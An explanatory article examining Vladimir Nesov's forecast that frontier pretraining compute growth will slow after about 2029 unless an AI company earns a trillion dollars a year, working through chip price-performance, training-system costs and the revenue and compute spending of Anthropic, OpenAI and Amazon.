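# Could AI companies earn a trillion dollars a year, and would that keep pretraining growing after 2029?

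## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this by training on an enormous quantity of text and other data, and the amount of arithmetic this takes is its training compute. Since 2022, the training compute of the largest models has grown several-fold each year, mainly because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), spent more on each generation.

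Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong about the hardware and money behind AI, thinks this pace cannot last much beyond 2029 unless some AI company takes in a trillion dollars a year, which he says "might well happen". In a comment there, he estimates that before any slowdown, models of 2028 to 2030 might use about 900 times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. If a company does earn that much, he expects one more step of growth, about as large as the ones that have been arriving every two years. That step might come only in the mid-2030s, because chip production would need years to catch up with the money.

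*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running collection of short notes, estimates that the recent two-year step delivered roughly 14 times the compute for 6 times the money. A trillion dollars a year would therefore pay for only about one more 14-fold increase, spread over more years than the last, and would not permanently restore the old pace of growth.

"Slowing" means slower growth, not a halt. In Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), the longer post behind the comment, the computing speed of the largest training systems grows about 3.55-fold a year while budgets rise. Once budgets stop rising, it still grows about 1.4-fold a year, doubling roughly every two years, because chips keep delivering more computation per dollar. In his older note, Nesov wrote that pretraining would "stop scaling before 2030", which reads like a halt, but he also allowed for the same gains from cheaper hardware.

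### Three questions in one

The comment combines three claims, and one could be true while another is false. The first concerns whether and when any company can reach a trillion dollars a year in sales. The second is that enough of that revenue would remain for a much larger training system after the developer pays its staff and runs its models for customers. The third is that no other obstacle, such as a shortage of chips, power or data, or a decision by developers to use their compute for something else, would stop pretraining from growing.

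Construction time alone could delay growth in computing capacity by years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives its best guess in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait for new capacity. It finds that this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to about 2035. The trillion dollars here is the price of the machines, whereas Nesov's comment is about one year's revenue. The delay applies most directly to all the compute a developer holds, and Epoch AI thinks single training runs might still keep growing quickly.

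Nesov's condition is also about one company's revenue. If three developers split a trillion dollars of revenue equally, each would have about $333 billion from which to plan a training run. The industry total matters only if developers pool their money, a workaround that Nesov's older note raises. It is less clear what counts as an AI company. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which already has very large sales from other businesses, and a trillion dollars of revenue at Alphabet would pay for a training system whether or not AI had earned it.

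### Pretraining, FLOP and training systems

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model. The model predicts the next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. Pretraining repeats this step trillions of times, but each repetition provides little information. GPT-4 has about 100,000 distinct tokens, and according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, picking out one of them conveys at most about 16 bits, as much as the results of 16 coin tosses.

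Later training stages refine the model. One that has grown quickly is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains the model on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. These later stages, and serving the finished model to users, compete with pretraining for chips. Nesov's claim covers only pretraining.

The claim is also not directly about how capable models become. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* who broadly agreed with it guessed that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not look much slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn how to use the compute they already have.

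The unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. The total for a training run is the number of chips, times the speed of each in FLOP per second, times the share of that speed achieved in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. For GPT-4, Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) starts from rumours of 20,000 to 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each capable of about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If they ran for three months at 40% of full speed, the total was about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

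Training compute can also be calculated from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Nesov's figures imply about six operations per token for each active parameter, so a model with 170 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data needs about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The calculation counts only active parameters because Nesov assumes that the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

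On this scale, 900 times GPT-4 is about 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. In his later post, Nesov estimates that a model will reach that level in 2028, followed by 8 × 10²⁸ in 2029 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031, which is more than 10,000 times GPT-4. The level in his comment therefore now looks too low for the end of the decade. Growth in his newer estimates still slows after 2029, from about fourfold a year between 2026 and 2029 to about 1.7-fold a year between 2029 and 2031. These estimates rely on rumoured chip counts and an outside forecast of the world's AI computing capacity, so the exact multiples deserve little weight.

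A training system is the set of chips that a developer can use together for one run, along with their buildings, networking and power supply. Its size can be given in chips, dollars or electrical power. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates the full cost of a system of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the kind used to train the largest models of 2024, at $4–5 billion. The comment's models for 2028 to 2030 train on 2-gigawatt systems of Rubin chips, a later Nvidia generation. A training system is only part of a developer's computing capacity. In the newer post, Nesov supposes that a developer with 10 gigawatts of its own capacity would use about 3 of them to pretrain its 2028 model.

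"Its own" here includes capacity that the developer rents. The owner may well be a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that has very large data centres. Renting replaces one huge upfront bill with yearly payments, usually under a multi-year contract. Such a contract is called a compute commitment, and the developer cannot always cancel it.

### Revenue, profit and cash

To see the difference between revenue and run rate, suppose a company called Tern sells access to a chatbot. Its monthly sales climb steadily from $0.45 billion in January to $1.55 billion in December. Its revenue for the year is the total of its sales, $12 billion. Its run rate in December is that month's sales times twelve, or $18.6 billion. Tern has not yet received that much money, and will only do so over the next year if sales hold up. When a company is growing this fast, its run rate can be about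 50% higher than its revenue for the year.

Tern spends $9 billion on running costs such as salaries and electricity. It also needs a training system that costs $10 billion and lasts five years. It can buy the system, or rent it for $3 billion a year on a five-year contract. Leaving out tax and interest, its first year looks like this:

| $ billion | Tern buys | Tern rents |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 12 | 12 |
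| Running costs, including rent | 9 | 12 |
| Depreciation (one year's share of the system's price) | 2 | 0 |
| **Profit** | 1 | 0 |
| Capital spending | 10 | 0 |
| **Free cash flow** | −7 | 0 |
| Rent still owed for later years | 0 | 12 |

Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on long-lasting assets such as chips and data centres. Accountants spread this cost over the years the assets are used when they calculate profit, but the company pays it upfront. Free cash flow is the cash left after running costs and capital spending. If Tern buys, it is profitable but still $7 billion short of cash, so it has to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. It breaks even if it rents, because the landlord has supplied the $10 billion, but Tern then owes another $12 billion in rent even if its customers leave.

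A developer that reports gross revenue will look bigger than an identical one that reports net revenue, which leaves out the cut kept by sales partners. Suppose $4 billion of Tern's sales went through a cloud company that kept $1 billion of it. Tern's gross revenue is $12 billion, and its net revenue is $11 billion. Profit is the same either way, because the partner's $1 billion is subtracted as a cost when calculating profit from gross revenue.

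A real buyer can be profitable and short of cash, as Tern is. Amazon (2026) reported net profit of $20.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Over the twelve months to September, its operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash, but its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion because it had bought so much property and equipment, largely for AI. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of the company that rents out computing, sold $46.0 billion in the quarter. Amazon quotes an annual run rate of $184 billion for AWS, which is four times those quarterly sales.

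### How much a trillion dollars is

No company has ever had a trillion dollars of revenue in a year. Amazon has come closest recently. It overtook Walmart to lead Fortune's (2026) ranking of the world's 500 largest companies, with revenue of just over $700 billion in 2025. For 2026, ABC Color's *Amazon gana 113.587 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) gives sales of $584 billion up to September and a company forecast of $240–247 billion for the last quarter, which would make about $824–831 billion for the year. An AI company with a trillion dollars of revenue would therefore bring in about a fifth more than Amazon's projected total for 2026. It would also have about a quarter as much revenue as the 38 technology companies on Fortune's list had in total in 2025, which was about $4 trillion.

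A trillion dollars of sales can leave very different amounts to spend, depending on the profit margin. In the third quarter, Amazon's North American segment, which is mostly retail, kept about 8% of its revenue as operating income (profit before interest and tax), while AWS kept about 39%. On a trillion dollars of sales, those margins would give roughly $80 billion and $390 billion. Neither margin applies directly to an AI developer, which doesn't have to buy and ship goods but must pay for the computing behind every answer.

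Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects AWS to become a business of more than $1 trillion in the next five to ten years (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Getting there in five years from a run rate of $184 billion would take growth of about 40% a year. Jassy projects that rate for 2027 and 2028, so it would have to hold for about three more years. Getting there in ten would take only about 18% a year. Jassy has an obvious interest in the forecast, which came alongside $220 billion of capital spending for 2026 that investors were already nervous about. AWS is also a poor proxy for the company in Nesov's condition, because it rents computers to AI developers, including OpenAI. Part of any trillion it took in would be money those developers had first earned or raised.

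## Why would pretraining slow once spending stops growing?

A developer can train with more compute by spending more money or by waiting until the same money buys faster chips. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* separates the two effects using three training systems spaced two years apart.

### Three training systems

| Year | Chips | Speed per chip (FLOP per second) | Speed of the system (FLOP per second) | One training run (FLOP) | Cost |
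|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 A100s | 0.3 × 10¹⁵ | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ | – |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ | $22–28 billion |

The 2022 system trained GPT-4. Systems like the one in the 2024 row trained GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Nesov wrote the 2026 row in 2025 as a forecast. It describes the data centre that Crusoe was building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

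To estimate the size of each training run, Nesov assumes that the chips run for 3.5 months at 40% of full speed. All the speeds in the table are for 16-bit arithmetic. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, which matters for the 2028 forecasts.

Between 2022 and 2026 the speed of the system rises roughly 160-fold. Spread evenly over four years, that is 3.55-fold a year.

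### Money and cheaper computing

With the cost column, we can split this growth into growth in the budget and growth in price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys after inflation.

A 2024 system cost about $45,000 per H100, including everything around the chip. Nesov estimates that a Blackwell system costs about $55,000 per chip, and each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The cost of one H100's worth of speed therefore fell from $45,000 in 2024 to about $22,000 in 2026. Price-performance grew about 1.42-fold a year, close to the 1.39-fold trend from Epoch AI that Nesov uses as a check. Over the same two years, the budget grew from $4–5 billion to $22–28 billion, about 5.5-fold, or 2.35-fold a year.

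Multiplying the two parts (2.35 × 1.42) gives about 3.34, not 3.55, mainly because the numbers cover different periods. The 3.55 is an average over 2022 to 2026, while both cost figures cover only 2024 to 2026, because the post has no cost for GPT-4's system. System speed grew 14-fold from 2022 to 2024 but 11-fold from 2024 to 2026. The later rate is about 3.3-fold a year, which roughly matches the product of the two parts. The split implies that about 70% of recent growth came from bigger budgets (on a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add instead of multiplying).

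### When the budget stops rising

If budgets kept growing 2.35-fold a year, a training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov calls the 2028 figure "borderline plausible" but thinks the 2030 figure probably won't be possible unless AI has become far more capable, and therefore far more lucrative, by then. The 2030 figure is three and a half times the $220 billion that Amazon planned for capital spending in 2026.

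These projections are sensitive to rounding. In his shorter note, Nesov rounds the step to sixfold and gets $150 billion for 2028 and $900 billion for 2030. Either way, the increase after 2028 is more than $600 billion, and the argument holds if someone is unwilling to fund it.

If the budget then stays at $140 billion, growth falls to the 1.4-fold a year that price-performance alone provides. Nesov describes this as 3.7 times slower, meaning that any given increase takes about 3.7 times as long. A tenfold increase takes under two years at 3.55-fold a year and almost seven years at 1.4-fold.

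The 22-year figure comes from the same comparison. Growing 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2028 multiplies compute by about 2,000, or roughly eleven doublings. At 1.4-fold a year, compute takes a little over two years to double, so eleven more doublings take about 22 years and end around 2050.

Even this slower growth is expensive. Chips do not get faster after they are bought, so a developer with a flat budget still has to buy a new system at the same price every couple of years. In a reply under the post, Nesov imagines a steady state in which one AI company spends $200 billion every two years, $140 billion of it on computing hardware and $60 billion on buildings and power. If a company could not sustain its spending, its pretraining would grow more slowly than 1.4-fold a year, or not at all.

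Assuming a perfectly flat budget until 2050 is too pessimistic, as Nesov conceded to a commenter. He compared the AI buildout to the dot-com boom. The largest projects around 2000, by the telecoms companies Global Crossing and Level 3, cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the hyperscalers could each afford about $80 billion a year, three or four times as much. If the largest AI companies of 2050 can spend three times as much per year as the biggest projects of 2027–2029, and put two years of spending into one system, that system would cost about $840 billion. The second 2,000-fold increase would then arrive around 2045. Nesov expects an uneven path, with "wailing and gnashing of teeth in the early 2030s" and then faster growth from a lower base.

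### How reliable are the two growth rates?

Epoch AI reports faster growth during the boom years. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The uncertainty range, fourfold to sixfold, excludes Nesov's 3.55.

The two figures mostly measure different things. Nesov compares the speed of the machines and holds the length of a training run at 3.5 months, but developers have been training their models for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and multiplying 3.55 by 1.4 gives almost exactly five. The match is partly luck, since the periods differ, but longer training explains most of the apparent conflict. Costs also roughly agree. The dashboard has training costs rising 3.5-fold a year, and 2.35 times 1.4 is about 3.3, as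 one would expect if longer runs use more chip time.

Longer training runs can't add to growth for much longer. Epoch AI argues that beyond about nine months, a developer does better to start a run later, and on current trends frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. Growth in training compute would then fall from about fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, even if budgets kept rising as before. Some slowing is therefore likely before spending becomes the constraint, unless developers respond by using more chips at once.

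After budgets level off, growth in pretraining depends on price-performance, and Epoch AI's latest figure for how fast that improves is a little higher than Nesov's. Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49 times as much performance each year as the year before. But price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. Less than four years of data with one big jump is a weak basis for predicting the next twenty. The figure also leaves out the networking, buildings and power that a training system needs.

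Those other costs turned out higher than Nesov first estimated. In a later note, he puts Abilene at $40–45 billion. About $27 billion of that is computing hardware, at $70,000 per chip including the networking between racks, and another $15 billion is Crusoe's buildings, power and cooling. In his breakdown of a 2024 system, servers and networking cost about $44,000 per H100. At these prices, the hardware cost of one H100's worth of speed fell from $44,000 to $28,000 in two years, an improvement of only about 1.25-fold a year.

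That is a single step between two rough estimates, and it should not replace the longer trend. It does show how much depends on small differences in the rate:

| Growth per year | Basis | Years to grow 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55-fold | Pace of 2022–2026 | 6 |
| 1.55-fold | Price-performance of 1.4, and budgets rising about 10% a year | 17 |
| 1.49-fold | Epoch AI's trend for chips since 2023 | 19 |
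| 1.4-fold | Nesov's calculation of 2025 | 22–23 |
| 1.25-fold | Nesov's later hardware prices, 2024–2026 | 34 |

At the slower rates in the table, the date of 2050 could shift to as early as about 2045 or as late as the early 2060s. The slowdown is still large in the most favourable case, where repeating the growth of 2022–2028 takes nearly three times as long as it did the first time.

One commenter on the post doubted that price-performance would keep improving at all, because chip designers have needed ever more research money to maintain the pace, and if spending on chips levels off, Nvidia's research budget presumably will too. If the commenter is right, pretraining would slow more than Nesov calculated. Nesov replied that he uses 1.4-fold as a starting point to adjust from and isn't confident in it. He added that the effect of this decade's spending boom on chip efficiency isn't yet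 visible, since advances in semiconductors take many years.

### Could chip makers' margins fall?

These costs are the prices customers pay, and a good part of what they pay Nvidia is profit. Another commenter expected most of that profit to disappear by 2030, as rivals and customers' own chips caught up. Data centres with Nvidia chips would then cost 30–60% less, so developers could buy a lot more compute on the same budget.

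In his reply, Nesov accepts the top of that range and calculates how much time it would save. Nvidia's reference design for a cluster of about a thousand H100s costs $33,800 per chip for servers and $8,200 for networking. He adds about $7,000 for extra networking, land, buildings and power, for a total of $49,000. He then assumes, as a deliberately extreme case, that 90% of the server price is profit that competition could remove. Removing it would cut the total by about $30,000, or 62%, so the same budget would buy about 2.6 times as much compute. Ordinary progress, at 1.4-fold a year, would deliver a similar gain in about 2.8 years. The second 2,000-fold increase would therefore take about 20 years instead of about 22.5. This gain would happen only once, and growth would then return to 1.4-fold a year.

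This reply seems right for the long run, and if anything it overstates the objection's strength. A later comment in the same thread puts Nvidia's margin at only about 25% of the cost of a data centre, so removing all of it would save less than a year. Another participant, who also expects price-performance to improve about 1.4-fold a year until 2045, had already included a fourfold gain from shrinking Nvidia margins in that forecast. If he is right that the trend depends on falling margins, they can't be counted again as an extra gain.

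In the early 2030s, however, a 2.6-fold gain spread over three years would raise annual growth from 1.4-fold to about 1.9-fold, enough to make a slowdown look fairly gentle. Whether that happens depends on when prices fall. Nesov points out that if they fall quickly, the extra compute arrives before 2029 and makes the contrast with the following decades sharper. Google, which designs its own chips, has probably had much of the benefit already. But a supplier has most reason to cut its prices when customers stop increasing their orders, which Nesov predicts will happen at the end of the decade. Companies that still depend on Nvidia could well get some of the saving then, when it would help offset the slowdown.

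A few other gains would also come only once. Lengthening training runs from Nesov's baseline of 3.5 months to nine months would provide about 2.6 times as much compute on the same machines, about the same gain as in his extreme case for margins. On Epoch AI's trend, though, developers will have used up this gain by about 2027. Reusing buildings would provide a smaller gain. Buildings last for 10 to 15 years and chips for about five, but new racks need so much more power and cooling that developers have had to put up new buildings for each generation. Once those needs stop growing, developers could refit old sites. Nesov thinks a company on the steady $200 billion budget might then gradually go from 5 gigawatts of capacity to 10 during the 2030s.

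### What happened to the 2026 forecast

The Abilene row's total of 400,000 chips is consistent with a post from Crusoe that pointed to about 50,000 chips per building, since the plan had eight buildings. For a while in 2025, the total had looked much too high because Bloomberg reported that the site would have only 64,000 GB200s, a Blackwell product, by the end of 2026. Nesov remarked that this was far too few for a frontier training system. The confusion was partly about units, since Nvidia uses the same name for a single chip, a board with several chips and a rack of 72. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at an event in March 2026 that the company was training a model at the site.

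Machines of the size in the 2026 row now exist. The row's 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP per second equals about 1.1 million H100s. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Musk's SpaceXAI, has the capacity of about 1.5 million. That figure is for the whole site, which may not spend all its time on one training run.

The training runs are further behind. Nesov now thinks that the largest models of 2026 took about 10²⁷ FLOP, a quarter of the amount in his table, on 300 megawatts of chips. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an eighth of the table's amount. Developers publish little about their training, so there may well be larger runs that Epoch AI could not estimate. Still, the row seems to have been about right for hardware and early for models. A developer has to install the chips, get them working together, pretrain for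 months and finish the model's later training before anyone outside sees the result, so a system that comes online during 2026 mostly produces the models of 2027.

### Nesov's revisions for 2028 and after

Budgets have not levelled off yet. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI also expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. These figures suggest that spending is still growing at least as fast as the 2.35-fold a year in Nesov's calculation, although they include the chips that serve customers and so don't measure the largest training system.

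The forecast for 2028 has changed the most. On the old trend, that year's system would need about 5 gigawatts. Nesov already doubted, in replies to his 2025 post, that anyone would build one so soon, because he saw too few signs of preparation. He thought a 2-gigawatt system was more likely in 2028, with 5-gigawatt systems following between 2029 and 2031. He was not sure of this, since in 2023 there had been no clear sign of a 1-gigawatt site for 2026 either.

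On its own, that change would have made the slowdown start earlier. Nesov estimates that a 5-gigawatt system arriving in 2030 instead of 2028 would have newer chips, giving it about 320 times the compute of the 2024 system. At the old pace of growth, the multiple would have reached about 2,000 by then.

A change in chip design restored the trend. Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, are only 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell on 16-bit numbers but 3.5 times as fast on 8-bit ones. Nesov reads this as a bet by Nvidia that developers can now pretrain even their largest models with 8-bit arithmetic. By his figures, a gigawatt of Rubin racks performs 5.6 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, so 2 gigawatts perform about 1.1 × 10²². That is roughly three quarters of the old projection for 2028, which was 1.5 × 10²² from 5 gigawatts.

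But the old projection counted 16-bit operations, and part of the recovery comes from counting 8-bit operations instead. A Blackwell chip also runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the Abilene system could do about 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second. Counted in 8-bit operations throughout, computing speed grows about fivefold in the two years from Abilene to 2 gigawatts of Rubin, compared with 12- or 13-fold on the old trend. A developer that had been pretraining in 16 bits gets the whole benefit of switching to 8 bits, but only once. Four-bit numbers might allow another step, and in 2025 Nesov thought they could help raise price-performance to about four times the trend by 2027–2028. He now considers 4-bit arithmetic probably too risky for pretraining the largest models.

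No single site under construction seems likely to match the old projection for 2028, which equals about 15 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion, which would overtake Colossus 2, to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Capacity could grow over the remaining eleven months of that year, and developers could link several sites for one run.

Nesov is more optimistic about the years up to 2030 in his newest notes. He expects a leading AI company to have about 40 gigawatts of its own capacity by the end of that year and to use about 10 of them for pretraining. His forecast for the models of 2031 rests on this. He now expects the big slowdown in compute to start in 2032 or later. The pace declines gradually in these notes. By his rough count, the largest models took one year to grow tenfold in total parameters, from 2025 to 2026. The next tenfold increase takes two years,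 to 2028, and the one after that takes four, to 2032.

The later date assumes much larger budgets than Nesov once thought likely. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) puts one gigawatt at $30–35 billion for computing hardware and $10–15 billion for buildings, cooling and power. At those prices, 10 gigawatts for pretraining would cost $400–500 billion to build, roughly three times the $140 billion that looked borderline in 2025. Spread over the life of the equipment and with electricity included, a gigawatt costs about $9–11 billion a year, so the 10 gigawatts would cost $90–110 billion a year, not counting the company's other 30 gigawatts. Nesov based the $140 billion on his judgement of what investors and customers would support, not on a hard limit on what a company could raise or earn, and his forecasts already exceed it.

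## How much revenue would the next tenfold step in training compute need?

Nesov's comment does not explain how he gets from the price of a training system to a trillion dollars of revenue. The formula below is a reconstruction, and he may have reasoned differently. It starts from the yearly cost of the system, which is its price spread over the years of use, plus power, upkeep and financing (interest, or the return that investors expect). A developer can spend only some of its revenue on this, because it also has to pay its staff and serve its customers. So:

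revenue needed = (system price ÷ years of use + yearly power, upkeep and financing) ÷ share of revenue spent on training compute

Suppose a system costs $100 billion, lasts five years and needs another $10 billion a year for power, upkeep and financing. Its yearly cost is $30 billion. A developer that spends 20% of its revenue on training compute would need $150 billion of revenue a year to afford it.

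### A tenfold step from $140 billion

Nesov considered a $140 billion system borderline plausible for 2028. A system ten times as fast would cost $1.4 trillion at the same prices. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, the cost of the larger system falls to about $714 billion after two years and $364 billion after four. After just under seven years, the developer could buy it with the original $140 billion budget.

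With five years of use, a 20% share of revenue and no other costs, the developer needs annual revenue equal to the price of the system. It pays a fifth of the price each year, and that payment is a fifth of its revenue. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions, with most results rounded to the nearest ten.

| $ billion | Step takes two years | Four years | About seven years |
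|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the new system | 714 | 364 | 140 |
| **Yearly revenue needed** | | | |
| 20% share, five years of use | 714 | 364 | 140 |
| 10% share | 1,430 | 730 | 280 |
| 35% share | 410 | 210 | 80 |
| 20% share, three years of use | 1,190 | 610 | 230 |
| 20% share, five years, with other costs | 1,070 | 550 | 210 |

The revenue needed depends most on the share of it spent on training compute. Lowering that share from 35% to 10% multiplies the revenue needed by 3.5, a larger effect than taking the step in two years instead of four.

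Five years of use seems about right for the chips. Anthropic rents Google's AI chips (TPUs) from Broadcom on five-year leases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Five years is too short for the buildings, and if they last 12 or 13 years and make up a bit over a quarter of the price, the revenue needed falls by about a sixth. But a developer that buys a new training system every two years still has to pay for the old one. The formula leaves out that cost, which is fair only if the old system goes on to do something useful, such as serving customers.

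The "other costs" row assumes that power, upkeep and financing add 10% of the system's price each year, or $10 for every $100 spent. The newsletter thezvi reports that Anthropic's junior debt, which gets repaid after its other debt, trades at a yield of around 8.5%. Repaying $100 over five years at that rate takes about $25.40 a year, compared with $20 without interest, so interest accounts for about $5.40 of the $10. The remaining $4.60 for power and upkeep is an assumption, equal to about $2 billion a year for a gigawatt of capacity that costs $45 billion to build.

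Those costs may be overestimates. Nesov estimates that a gigawatt costs $9–11 billion a year in total, about 22% of its construction cost, while the table's last row uses 30%. At 22%, the two-year step would need about $790 billion of revenue instead of $1,070 billion. Better-backed loans are also cheaper than junior debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes one such loan, in which investors led by Apollo-managed funds lend $34.5 billion for TPUs that Anthropic will use. Broadcom backs part of the debt, and the lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. The formula uses a yearly cost because Anthropic needs only enough income to make the payments.

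The figures in the table also depend on how fast chips improve. The two-year step costs about $630 billion at Epoch AI's rate of 1.49-fold a year, and about $900 billion at the 1.25-fold a year implied by Nesov's later hardware prices. The gap is wider for the four-year step, which costs $280 billion at the faster rate and $570 billion at the slower one, because the developer depends on chip progress for longer.

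### What share do Anthropic and OpenAI spend?

Companies must publish their accounts before selling shares to the public in the United States, and Anthropic did so on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives the same compute figure, rounded. Compute and infrastructure spending was therefore 55% of revenue.

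The split of that 55% is less certain, because Anthropic runs its chips as one pool for all its work and does not disclose how it allocates the cost. Tom's Hardware estimated it by subtracting from the total $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and $0.64 billion for free access to Claude, the most that free access could have cost. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 36% of revenue, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

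OpenAI has not published its accounts, but Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported on audited documents for 2025 that the Financial Times then verified. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* reports from the same documents that OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue that year and spent $19.18 billion on research and development, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing. Serving customers cost $7.5 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, about 81% of that also went to Microsoft, or roughly $6.1 billion.

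The payments to Microsoft give a rough estimate of OpenAI's compute costs, because some of the money may have paid for other things and OpenAI may have rented some compute elsewhere.

| $ billion | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 (paid to Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 13.07 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 6.1 |
| Free access | 0.12 | 0.64 | not separated |
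| Training, research and internal use | 1.20 | 5.93 | 10.6 |
| All compute as a share of revenue | 200% | 55% | 128% |
| Training, research and internal use as a share of revenue | 103% | 36% | 81% |

Anthropic and OpenAI each devote about two thirds of their compute spending to research and training (66% at Anthropic in 2026 and about 64% at OpenAI). OpenAI planned to keep a similar split. Early in 2026 it expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, about two thirds of it (nearly $440 billion) on training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). Those amounts are already out of date, because OpenAI's planned compute bill rose from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

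Training would take very different shares of the two companies' revenue, however, and only Anthropic's 36% looks like a share a company could pay out of its own sales. OpenAI spent more on compute than it earned in 2025. Investors covered the difference, and the company expected to keep using up their money until 2030. It forecast revenue of $30 billion in 2026, around $62 billion in 2027 and, if we add up The Decoder's figures for each line of business, about $280 billion in 2030. With steady growth between 2027 and 2030, it would take in roughly $650 billion over the five years, and the $440 billion for training would be about two thirds of that.

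OpenAI also keeps a smaller share of its revenue than Anthropic after paying to serve its users. This share, called gross margin, was 39% for OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* (2026). Anthropic kept about 85% in the first half of the year. Free users probably explain much of the gap, since only about 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users pay for a subscription. However, the two companies may classify serving costs differently, so a direct comparison is risky.

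### How long could a company keep up that share?

Anthropic spent 36% of its revenue on training, research and internal use, which is close to the most it could afford without outside money. It roughly broke even in the first half of 2026, with an operating loss of $693 million. If it had spent 20% instead, it would have made an operating profit of about $2 billion, or 12% of revenue. In the formula, 20% therefore represents a modestly profitable company, and 35% represents one that spends nearly all the money left after its other costs on better models.

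The percentages would be somewhat higher on net revenue, because Anthropic's reported revenue includes the cut its sales partners take, which it counts as a marketing cost. Partner fees and marketing together came to about 19% of revenue. Even if partner fees made up all of that, the share for training, research and internal use would rise from 36% to 45%.

One half-year is a poor guide when revenue is growing this fast. Anthropic orders its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so a jump in sales lowers compute's share of revenue. In the first quarter of 2025, compute cost two and a half times revenue. By the second quarter of 2026 it cost 48% of revenue. In the third quarter the share rose to 58%, or $9.9 billion on $17 billion of revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Anthropic had secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term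 deals, which it said were much more expensive than multi-year contracts. For the first nine months of 2026, the increase in compute costs given in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or 57% of revenue.

Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) reports that the company's revenue run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October. If revenue stayed at that level, these payments alone would take 87% of it. To bring compute back down to 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need to earn about $129 billion over the year, even if it bought nothing beyond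 what it has already ordered.

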